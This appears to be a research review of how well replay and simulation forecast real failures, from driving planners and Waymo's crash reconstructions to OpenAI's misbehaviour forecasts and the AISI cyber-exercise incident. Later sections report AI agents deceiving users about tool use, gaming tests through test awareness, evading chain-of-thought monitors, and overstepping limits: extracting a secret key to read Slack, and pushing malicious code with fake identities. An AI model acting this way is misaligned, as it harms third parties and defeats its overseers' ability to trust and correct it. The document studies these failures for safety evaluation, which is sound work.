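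Of the parts of the NAVSIM score that were compared, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive score (0.83) and avoiding collisions had the lowest (0.45). Eight planners are too few to be sure of that order, and a rough 95% interval for the collision correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. All eight planners also avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of cases, which left little variation to measure.

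These numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the Bench2Drive score combines crashes and other violations with how much of each route the car completes. The planner SafeDrive was best at avoiding collisions in NAVSIM but came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. But they also say the version they used reports slowness separately from the main score, so the cause is uncertain. Researchers would need to compare collisions in the two tests to find out whether replay predicts safety.

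Replay may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Waymo, a driverless taxi company, found that closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as it scaled up a single family of models. The relationship did not hold between different designs. This suggests that the customer-service company should be more cautious about a replay result when the candidate comes from a different model family.

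*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends reporting a reactive test alongside them. This is sensible, but all the comparisons so far are between two simulations, and none shows that either one predicts crashes on real roads.

### Making the recording respond

Each way of improving on simple replay removes one error and adds or leaves another. NAVSIM's short scenes no longer penalise a safe path for differing from the human's, and they give the recorded traffic less time to become unrealistic. In the braking example, the false crash would still occur with the original 18-metre gap, but a 25-metre gap would have delayed it until just after the four-second limit. However, short scenes also miss failures that build slowly. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, falls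 behind schedule and eventually runs out of time, but over four seconds it would lose almost no time.

The reactive mode in nuPlan removes the false crash by letting the car behind brake. It controls other vehicles with the same rule that drives the planner IDM:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)^δ − (*s*\* ÷ *s*)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* the desired gap. The exponent δ controls how gradually the car approaches its desired speed. As the gap closes, the last term grows and the car brakes. These simulated drivers introduce a new error because they are too well behaved. Dauner and colleagues call them unrealistically passive, since they stick to the middle of the lane, and call replayed drivers excessively aggressive. A planner that pushes into traffic might do well in this simulation but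 cause crashes among real drivers.

A simulator can instead control the other cars with models trained on recorded traffic, as TrafficSim did in 2021. These simulated drivers can change lanes, hesitate and take risks as people do, which removes some of that artificial politeness. But logs contain few near-crashes, so the models have little training data for the situations that matter most for safety. They also learn how people behave around human drivers, who may not brake or merge the way the tested car does. A language model that plays a customer has a similar limit if the candidate does something no customer in its training data faced.

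A camera-based planner needs images as well as moving traffic, and once the car leaves its recorded path, the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. Software can build a three-dimensional scene from the sensor log and render new images from the car's current position. It has to infer anything the original sensors didn't see, such as the far side of a parked van, and its errors tend to grow as the car moves farther from the recorded path. A planner might brake for a smudge in the image or miss a pedestrian whom the software rendered badly. nuPlan avoids this by giving planners the positions of surrounding objects, so it can't test whether they would have detected those objects.

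### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Waymo has used simulation to estimate how its driving software would have handled real fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo now operates. They left out crashes without usable records, vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads that Waymo's maps didn't cover properly and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed the remaining 72 crashes from police reports and other evidence.

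The simulated Waymo car took the place of one human driver at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action started the events that led to the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react. (Some crashes provided both roles.)

If the human driver had been speeding and the Waymo car kept to the limit, the two vehicles might miss each other by luck. In most two-vehicle cases, Scanlon and colleagues therefore timed the Waymo car's approach so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other driver then stayed on a fixed path, even if the real driver had braked or swerved. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

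The fixed path usually makes the test harder, because real drivers often try to avoid a crash. It could occasionally make the test easier, since a real driver might swerve in the same direction as the Waymo car.

In the initiator's role, the Waymo car avoided all 52 crashes. It mostly needed only to drive normally, because many of the human initiators had run a red light, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of 4 more. The other 3 were unchanged, and in each one another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

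Waymo told the public in *Replaying real life* (2021) that its software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which its car was struck from behind. That is accurate, but "mitigated" covers a wide range. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one case, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that crashes caused by humans can't reveal every way the software might cause one. The simulations also mostly left out other traffic and used average sensor performance. The human comparison sets a low standard, since the study included only drivers who had been in a fatal crash, and an attentive driver might have avoided some of the same crashes.

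### The simulation beside the road record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower: about 3, when the human rate implied about 58. (The 82% matches the share of responder crashes avoided in the simulation, but this is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.)

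The comparison by type of crash is more informative.

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected at human rates | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | −48% |

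Front-to-rear crashes stand out in both the simulation and the road record, where they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The simulation thus gave a fair idea of where the software would help least. It had no failures with pedestrians or cyclists, while the road record has 16 injury crashes involving them. These results are compatible because the simulation included only 16 pedestrian cases. Even if those cases were independent, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%.

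The match still supports the simulation only loosely. Scanlon and colleagues tested software from February 2021 on fatal crashes in one city, while the road record covers many later versions, five metropolitan areas and mostly minor injuries. The road record also counts motorcycle crashes separately, so the categories differ slightly, and it includes crashes that Waymo's own software caused, which the simulation could not predict.

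Waymo called its road data "unequivocal" in September 2026. The data are strong evidence that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the roads where they operate. The result may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The record also can't confirm the simulation's findings on fatal crashes, its main subject. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would put the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall rate of traffic deaths in the United States.

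One could check the simulation directly by forecasting how often one version of the software will have each type of crash and then counting those crashes on the road, but the 2021 study made no such forecast.

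## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked against live use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave, and later counted how often it did. The method, which they call deployment simulation, usually predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. But its forecasts of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming the rates would not change.

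### From old conversations to a tested forecast

The researchers draw prefixes (conversations cut off just after a user's message) at random from recent use of the current model, and the candidate model writes the next reply to each. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They then finalise the grading instructions for every kind and run the grader on the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on live conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

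Using the same grader on both samples keeps the comparison fair, but a good match doesn't prove that either rate is correct, since the grader may miss the same failures in both. For deception, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model still deceived users but its reasoning no longer showed it, the forecast and the live count would both fall.

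The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact.

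They also needed something to compare the forecasts with. One alternative is to assume that every rate will be the same as it was under the previous model. Another is to use the difficult prompts that OpenAI already runs for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These prompts are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine of the eleven types of harmful content.

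### Large changes and exact rates

Live rates for those nine types changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases after GPT-5. Forecasts from replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of those cases, and forecasts from the difficult prompts got it right in 7.

Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, although replay got all 4 right. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Replay's success with extremism rested on very few replies. It predicted an increase for GPT-5.4 because the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of about one reply in a sample of about 200,000.

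OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Over 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and those that are common under one model are usually common under the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with live rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

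The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

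For the formal test, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of live replies and *K* is the number that the grader flagged. The penalty is lowest when *p* equals the live rate. Replay had a lower penalty than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test of whether replay was better gave a *p*-value of 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

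This result depends heavily on three common or badly predicted behaviours, so it doesn't show that replay is useless. Replay did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts on the list, replay would have had the lower average penalty.

Replay also did better on larger changes, which matter more. When the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 when the change was smaller. The old rate is hard to beat as a forecast when the rate changes little. But a developer can't know before the release which rates will change, so they can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust.

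Replay forecast rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the difficult prompts were easy to beat. To turn a score on the prompts into a rate, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line for each type of content using only three earlier models. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast would have beaten the difficult prompts by nearly as much on the same nine types.

### Calculator hacking

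The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, a user who asks for the monthly payment on a loan might see the model apparently look something up when it has only done a calculation. The answer may be correct, but the user is misled about its source. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Longterm Wiki attributes it to a training bug.

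The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prediction was based on only about three cases, but chance can't explain the gap, since even a generous allowance for it would raise the predicted rate only to about 4 or 5 per 100,000. A developer relying on the replay would have concluded that the problem had nearly disappeared since GPT-5.2, but the live rate about tripled.

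Yet replay can reveal that this behaviour exists, even when it gives a poor estimate of how often it will happen. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, when it was much more common. The audit of live conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, as they had predicted.

The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 as 92% and 54%, but mentions neither the 21-fold error nor the failure to beat the old rates.

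### Three versions of one forecast

Registering a forecast publicly in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to fit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the competing forecasts. A coding error had made the forecasts from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The researchers had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecasts from old rates look worse. Correcting these mistakes reduced replay's apparent advantage in both comparisons.

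| Version | *p*-value against old rates | *p*-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying mistake alone accounts for the rise from 0.20 to 0.66. The conclusion was never very secure, because one wrong number could change it this much.

Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. If they had published only the final analysis, readers would probably have assumed that the successful comparison was planned in advance. Anyone can see how the result changed by reading the registered versions.

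The April forecasts are still useful evidence about the improved method, since nobody can fit a forecast to results they haven't seen. But they came too late to inform the release. Only the March forecasts could have done that, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. (Even their timing is slightly unclear. Williams and colleagues say they registered them before the release, but the measurement period was to start seven days after the release and started on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. The difference hardly matters, because the measurements hadn't begun.)

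### Test environment or changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live system, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in live use, 10 times when the new model is replayed on its own conversations, and 12 times when it is replayed on its predecessor's. The first two measurements use the same model and conversations, so the fourfold gap between them must come from the test environment. The difference between 10 and 12 comes from the conversations. The forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 3.3 rather than 4 because the second error slightly offsets the first.

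For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can correct a faulty environment but can't control what users ask. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models with similar uses, and a release that let ChatGPT do something entirely new could change the conversations much more.

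Before a release, a developer can check the replay environment by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations, where the live rates are already known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The replayed rates typically differed from the live rates by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

The same check can correct a forecast. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but its live rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, 3% lower than GPT-5.2's. Reducing GPT-5.2's live rate by 3% gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5, but it still predicts a fall when the rate rose. For the nine types of content with published figures, this correction would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about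 1.5 to 1.4. OpenAI now uses a similar comparison between replays when it predicts changes.

The rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked them weekly and found that they typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Only the biggest changes between models exceeded the biggest changes within a deployment. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation). School terms, holidays and news events can also change what people ask.

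Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations would have worked better. The customer-service company could replay the last few weeks before a launch for its main forecast, and use last December's log separately to prepare for Christmas.

### Whether the model can tell

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues looked for this awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how developers might grade or monitor it.

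| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests ranged from school mathematics competitions to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. They were easy to recognise as tests, often from their format, such as a request to write a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

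On all three measures, replay was far closer to real use than traditional tests were. The experiment doesn't quite support OpenAI's conclusion that models don't seem able to distinguish replay from real use. GPT-5.2 judged each conversation separately and had to say whether it looked like a test in general. It might have done better if it had known what a replay looks like.

The replayed conversations in this experiment were also GPT-5.2's own. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from another model. A candidate that recognised its predecessor's style might realise something was odd, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

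### Replaying agents with simulated tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because a single session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. Restarting from a saved state, as described earlier, works only if someone can restore everything the agent might touch. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, and the newer GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn.

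The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator could return the result from the original session. This also reproduced temporary faults, which matter because an unexpected failure often leads an agent to misbehave. The copy of the code included files not yet saved to the project's history, and the simulator could run many commands in that copy and return the real output.

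The researchers measured realism by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulation half the time. This judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested helped on its own.

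Some of this improvement may be specific to the judge, because AI agents revised the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately trying to fool the judge and to make it harder to fool. This resembles tuning a trading rule on one price history. Later results were lower with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulation 42% of the time in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in tests of GPT-6 Astra. However, the models being tested had also changed.

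### Why a convincing simulation can give the wrong harm rate

A judge's verdicts mostly reflect ordinary sessions, while harm depends on rare moments in a few sessions. Suppose that a tool refuses permission for something in 1% of real sessions, and that the agent finds a way around the refusal in 5% of those cases. If nothing else causes harm, the harm rate is 0.05%. If the simulator never refuses permission, the simulated harm rate is zero. Even a judge that noticed every missing refusal and guessed at random in all other sessions would pick the simulation as the real one 49.5% of the time, the score that Williams and colleagues obtained.

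Conversely, a simulator that always put its error messages in the wrong format would be easy to spot, but the harm rate measured with it could still be right if the format didn't affect the agent.

Comparing the rates of misbehaviour directly is more informative. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were similar to those in the original sessions ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This supports the simulation's accuracy for misbehaviour common enough to measure, but provides little evidence about anything much rarer.

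OpenAI also predicted from replays that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with a later release, GPT-5.6 Sol, than with GPT-5.5. It reported that it then monitored how staff used the model and found increases of similar size. Agents need this kind of check most, but OpenAI gave no figures for it. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't depend only on logs from its predecessor.

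OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of them for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be luck, and a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's permission.

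Astra may not have improved as much as those numbers suggest. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replay therefore matched real use less closely here than in the ChatGPT experiment. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so part of the drop in flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

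A monitor can also underestimate the severity of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated as serious, so they might have overlooked the rest.

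### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments with ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of the GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

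*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its live rate, even though the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those conversations. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. One likely reason is that WildChat contains few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

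Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could have been due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the effect was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model was hiding its doubts without seeing them in the chain of thought.

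Anyone can use WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

These results don't show that short public chats can measure the risk of serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect how good each model is in general. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with another judge and got nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

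### Forecasts without a score

A record of forecasts is most useful if it includes every forecast, and this one already has gaps. OpenAI published replay estimates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and warned that they might contain significant biases. By July it had changed its methods so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with the live rates. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release discussed here for which OpenAI both committed to its ChatGPT forecasts before seeing the outcomes and published a score for them.

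Forecasts also can't be checked against public use when a company cancels a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). If companies hold back the models with the most alarming forecasts, the published record will consist mostly of reassuring forecasts, and we would learn how often those are wrong but not how often alarming ones are.

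The newer forecasts also involve many comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported four changes from GPT-5.5 that passed its statistical test, including a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content. The test has a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI didn't correct for the number of kinds tested. If it tested about 20, as before, it should expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

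### Dangers outside ordinary use

OpenAI says that its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Two outside organisations tried to provoke misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, gave it difficult security exercises with simulated tools, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for simulated open-source projects and invented fake identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

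OpenAI had found nothing in its coding replay that it classed as part of a broader misaligned plan. That is consistent with the result of the security exercise, because staff rarely give a coding agent a nearly impossible security task with the internet left on. The 60 of 499 figure also isn't a harm rate for ordinary use. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute couldn't say how much this affected its behaviour.

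Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Misbehaviour was rare, but Apollo didn't consider that substantial evidence either way. Such awareness was much less common in the replayed coding tasks, so their results are easier to interpret, but only for the kinds of work OpenAI's staff had already given to an agent.

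## Reconstructed incidents and continued failures

The worst failures seldom appear in a sample of ordinary use, but once one has happened, investigators can reconstruct it and find out what caused it. The best-documented case began in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer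 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The exercise was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions left the agent with no permitted way to succeed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it wrongly thought they were part of the exercise.

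### Resuming the task with different facts

Long sessions exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the record just as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then used this summary to give the model up to 16 new pieces of information. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

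They tested each of ten models at nine levels of detail, from no added facts to all 16, with 25 trials at each level. In every trial they also replaced misleading words such as "persona", so even the version with no added facts was clearer than the original summary.

Mythos 5 continued the attack, by either preparing or attempting one, in all 25 trials with the full set of facts. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, this result implies a true rate above about 89% in this situation. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 trials. The instruction clearly worked far better than the facts had, although with so few trials the true rate with the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

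### What the models did and what they said

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave models the same summaries and, instead of letting them resume, asked whether continuing would harm a real person. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Adding more facts made that answer more common but did not change how often the model attacked when allowed to resume. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

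The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The gap may exist because a direct question brings up harm, which may never come up in a model's reasoning during a task. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. Either way, the customer-service company can't rely on its candidate's answer to a question about suspicious refunds to predict whether it will pay one.

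Many of Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it had been released in June of that year.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because all the invalid arguments they found favoured continuing, and because Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Claude models did. The first reason is weaker because the maintainer was a real person, so any argument that the maintainer was simulated was likely to be a bad one. A fairer test would also include a simulated maintainer and count the bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

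### Anthropic's replays of similar incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the worst case about as serious as an earlier incident in its own testing, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site while trying to break into a fictional company.

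Anthropic had already replayed that earlier incident in detail. It showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real in its reasoning. The model could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so during the task.

Changing the evidence gave much the same result as AISI's experiment. At one point in the record, adding signs of a real connection raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued with the unsanctioned action stayed near 45%. Adding a single line that explicitly said the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish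 it.

AISI's added facts were also plain, but including them did not prevent the failures. The two incidents differ in many ways, but the position of the information may partly explain the different results, since Anthropic's line came right before the next action, while AISI's facts were in a long summary. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task.

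| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Testing a repair by regenerating only one reply can therefore overstate how well the repair works. If the customer-service company adds a reminder about refund policy and replays only the next step, it might measure something like the 90% and miss the effect fading in later steps.

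Replay also changed the interpretation of an incident that had seemed to end well. An internal Anthropic research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the recorded ending was probably lucky. A log records only one outcome for each situation, so the log alone can't show whether that outcome was typical.

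The same model had started searching for other targets after its assigned one went offline. Anthropic tried telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay that started when the model discovered the target was gone, it ended the task within four turns.

### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the July attack was a one-off. In each challenge, the model had already failed several times and might turn to attacking outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

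| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
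| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

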